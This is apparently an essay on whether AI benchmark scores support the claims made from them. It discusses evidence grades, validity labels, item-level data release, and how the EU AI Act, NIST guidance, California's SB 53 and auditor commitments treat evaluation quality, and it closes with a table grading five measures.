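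The main advantage of the claim rule is that imperfect measures remain useful. Salaudeen and colleagues object to the habit of discarding a measurement because it doesn't fully capture the attribute it was designed for. Nobody could design a new test for every claim, and there are already more benchmarks than anyone can track, so it makes sense to find out which claims the existing ones can support.

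A developer can benefit from a broad claim without making it. Readers who see 99% under the heading "child safety" in a system card may conclude that the model is safe for children. If anyone objects, the developer can reply that it only reported a pass rate on its own prompts. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking exactly what is being claimed. That works for a regulator who can insist on an answer, but not for a parent reading the table, who has nobody to ask.

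Sometimes one person publishes a score and another draws the conclusion from it. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A benchmark's developers may have claimed only that it tests biology questions, while under the law the result counts as a sign of danger to society. The claim rule would therefore have to apply to anyone who uses a score, including the regulator.

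### Grades for the evidence

Someone also has to decide when the evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues grade each kind of validity as reasonable, calling for caution, or insufficient, and admit that the grades are subjective. Labels could at least make these judgments visible.

A recent review of metrics for research software, the programs that scientists write for their work, offers a simple set. Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, draw on 49 references and use three grades. "Established" means direct empirical support, "emerging" means partial or related support, and "anticipated" means that the idea still needs empirical study. Some of their grades are:

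| What the metrics concern | Grade |
|---|---|
| Software quality, such as test coverage and defect density | Established |
| Reuse | Established for citations, emerging for signals such as downloads |
| Community health, such as response times | Emerging |
| Effort of reviewing AI-generated code | Established in industry, but not for research software |
| Origin of AI-generated code | Anticipated |

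The grade for review effort is the most informative because it specifies the setting. The least informative is the grade for software quality, which covers a whole family of metrics, although Malviya-Thakur and colleagues note that the predictive power of cyclomatic complexity varies a great deal between languages and studies. A reader who sees "established" could easily assume it applies to every metric in the family and every use.

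*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) avoids this by labeling individual claims and pieces of evidence. It also has a category for null or conflicting evidence, which the three grades lack, so it can distinguish failed measures from unstudied ones. Reviewers who rechecked some of its grades lowered six because the source had shown a danger or a related result, but not that the proposed remedy worked. Researchers could make the same mistake with AI measures by citing a study that shows jailbreaks are common as evidence that a particular jailbreak score is valid.

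Labels also go out of date. *Position* (2026) proposes that each result carry a period of validity: perhaps weeks for labels from crowd workers, months for a controlled study, and no limit for a formal proof. Expired evidence would count as "uncertain, not disproved". The principle is sound, but fixed periods are a poor way to apply it. A validation study of an AI scorer becomes doubtful when the company replaces the scorer, whether that happens after a week or two years. IEEE 1061 has a better rule, which ties revalidation to a change of setting.

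The same paper caps the reliability of a combined score at that of its weakest evidence. A suite that mixes crowd labels with controlled studies could have a reliability of at most 0.70. The cap would stop a developer from hiding a weak test inside an average, but it would also penalise a company for adding a rough test of a new risk to a well-validated suite. Reporting the rough test separately would avoid the penalty.

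The most serious difficulty is that labels are measures too. *AgentStripes* (2026) assigns AI agents to levels that combine their capability with the strength of the evidence for it. Its developers set all the parameters by judgment or as engineering choices, and state that "none is calibrated against outcomes". An agent at a higher level may therefore fail just as often as one at a lower level. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues don't report how often two people would give the same grade, and leave that to a later study.

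Both weaknesses are testable. Two teams could label the same measures independently and publish how often they agree. Later, someone could check whether measures with high grades held up better in new studies than measures with low ones. Until then, a few plain words are safer than a numerical grade like "evidence: 0.73". Malviya-Thakur and colleagues warn that decimal places can make a noisy signal seem authoritative.

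### Leaving the judgment to readers

The open rule avoids official grades. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish results for every test item, not just the totals. Stewart and colleagues could show that copyright requests behave differently from other items in HarmBench only because they had the responses to individual items. Readers can spot the swapped refusal rates in Yu and colleagues' exposure table because the paper prints the numbers behind each result.

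If developers published all their evaluation results, they could no longer release only the flattering scores, though a journalist or a rival could still quote the results selectively. Most readers don't have time to examine thousands of responses. Few of Sonar's users knew what to do with a coupling figure for their own code, and a hospital choosing a chatbot it didn't build would find evaluation results even harder to use.

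Some test items shouldn't be public. A successful answer to a request for help building a weapon is itself dangerous, and developers can train on prompts once they are public. Giving qualified researchers confidential access would preserve much of the benefit of publication, but most readers would then have to trust someone else's judgment, much as they would with labels.

### What laws and voluntary commitments ask for

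No major set of AI rules limits developers to validated measures. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) noted that the EU was then the only jurisdiction with such a requirement, and that no standards existed for the quality of the evaluations. They proposed four aims: internal validity (the result is sound under the conditions tested), external validity (it carries over to other conditions), reproducibility and portability.

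Three of the four now appear in guidance based on the EU's code of practice. METR's (2025) framework text, which draws on the code, includes scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, along with open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but they may also show it in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

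The code is more specific about how to run a test. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. This means drawing out the model's full ability with suitable tools and prompts. Elicitation affects validity because a test that draws out only half of a model's hacking skill will understate the danger. The code also requires developers to have independent outside evaluators assess the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, one for developers who have shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one and one for those who have made reasonable efforts but found no evaluator.

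The Act also relies on a proxy, presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. Like lines of code, these operations are easy to count but only loosely related to what people care about. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the code's safety chapter said they expected the obligations to cover about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the threshold might soon stop working as intended.

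In the United States, guidance from the standards agency NIST is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for validity "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report* announces another publication, which offers statistical models for benchmark results. These models help more with reliability than with construct validity. A draft framework from August 2026 comes closer to the claim rule. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says that organisations would build assessments around their own stated objectives. Each custom test would then need its own evidence.

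California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The summary must include the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law lets developers choose which tests to run.

Six companies have agreed, under the White House accord of September 2026, to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it described and published every result, which would prevent it from reporting only favourable scores. But auditing a score doesn't validate it as a measure of safety, just as checking a file's line count doesn't show that longer files have more faults.

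Technical guidance is plentiful too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 studies and identified construct validity as a key challenge. Yet Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does not cover the interpretation of results, and unsupported claims usually arise there. Regulators have some reason to avoid a list of approved benchmarks, because a benchmark can saturate or leak into training data long before legislators amend the law. They could instead require developers to state what each score offered as evidence of safety is supposed to show and which studies support that interpretation.

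### Labels for five measures

The table below uses the three grades from Malviya-Thakur and colleagues and adds a fourth, "conflicting", for results that count against a claim. Each grade applies to one claim, and the last column names an event or study that should prompt a reassessment.

| Measure | Claim | Grade | Main evidence | Review after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling between objects | Classes with high values have more faults | Established | Significant in 64% of 94 data sets, not significant in 3% | A change of tool or programming language |
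| OpenAI's deployment simulation | It forecasts how common a type of bad reply will be | Emerging | Right about the direction of change in 20 of 27 comparisons, at one company | New tools or features in the product |
| OpenAI's Challenging Prompts | They show whether a type of bad reply will become more common | Conflicting | Right in 7 of 13 comparisons with larger changes | A new set of prompts |
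| Privacy scores from usage-policy benchmarks | They rank models by how well they protect privacy | Conflicting | Average correlation of 0.290 between benchmarks, for 13 models | Agreement on one definition of privacy harm |
| Anthropic's influence campaign test | It shows whether a model could manipulate real people | Anticipated | Simulated targets only | A study with human volunteers |

Several of these grades are debatable. A strict grader might mark the deployment simulation lower because, on average, it didn't clearly do better than repeating the previous model's rates. Another might grade Challenging Prompts "anticipated" rather than "conflicting" because it had only 13 comparisons.

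Changing the claim can change the grade without any new data. Challenging Prompts can support the claim that a new model handles those cases better than the old one, as long as the graders are accurate. Coupling would lose its top grade if the claim were that reducing it prevents faults, because the studies show only an association. A fraud score from the benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared would deserve "emerging", because those benchmarks agreed much better on fraud than on privacy.
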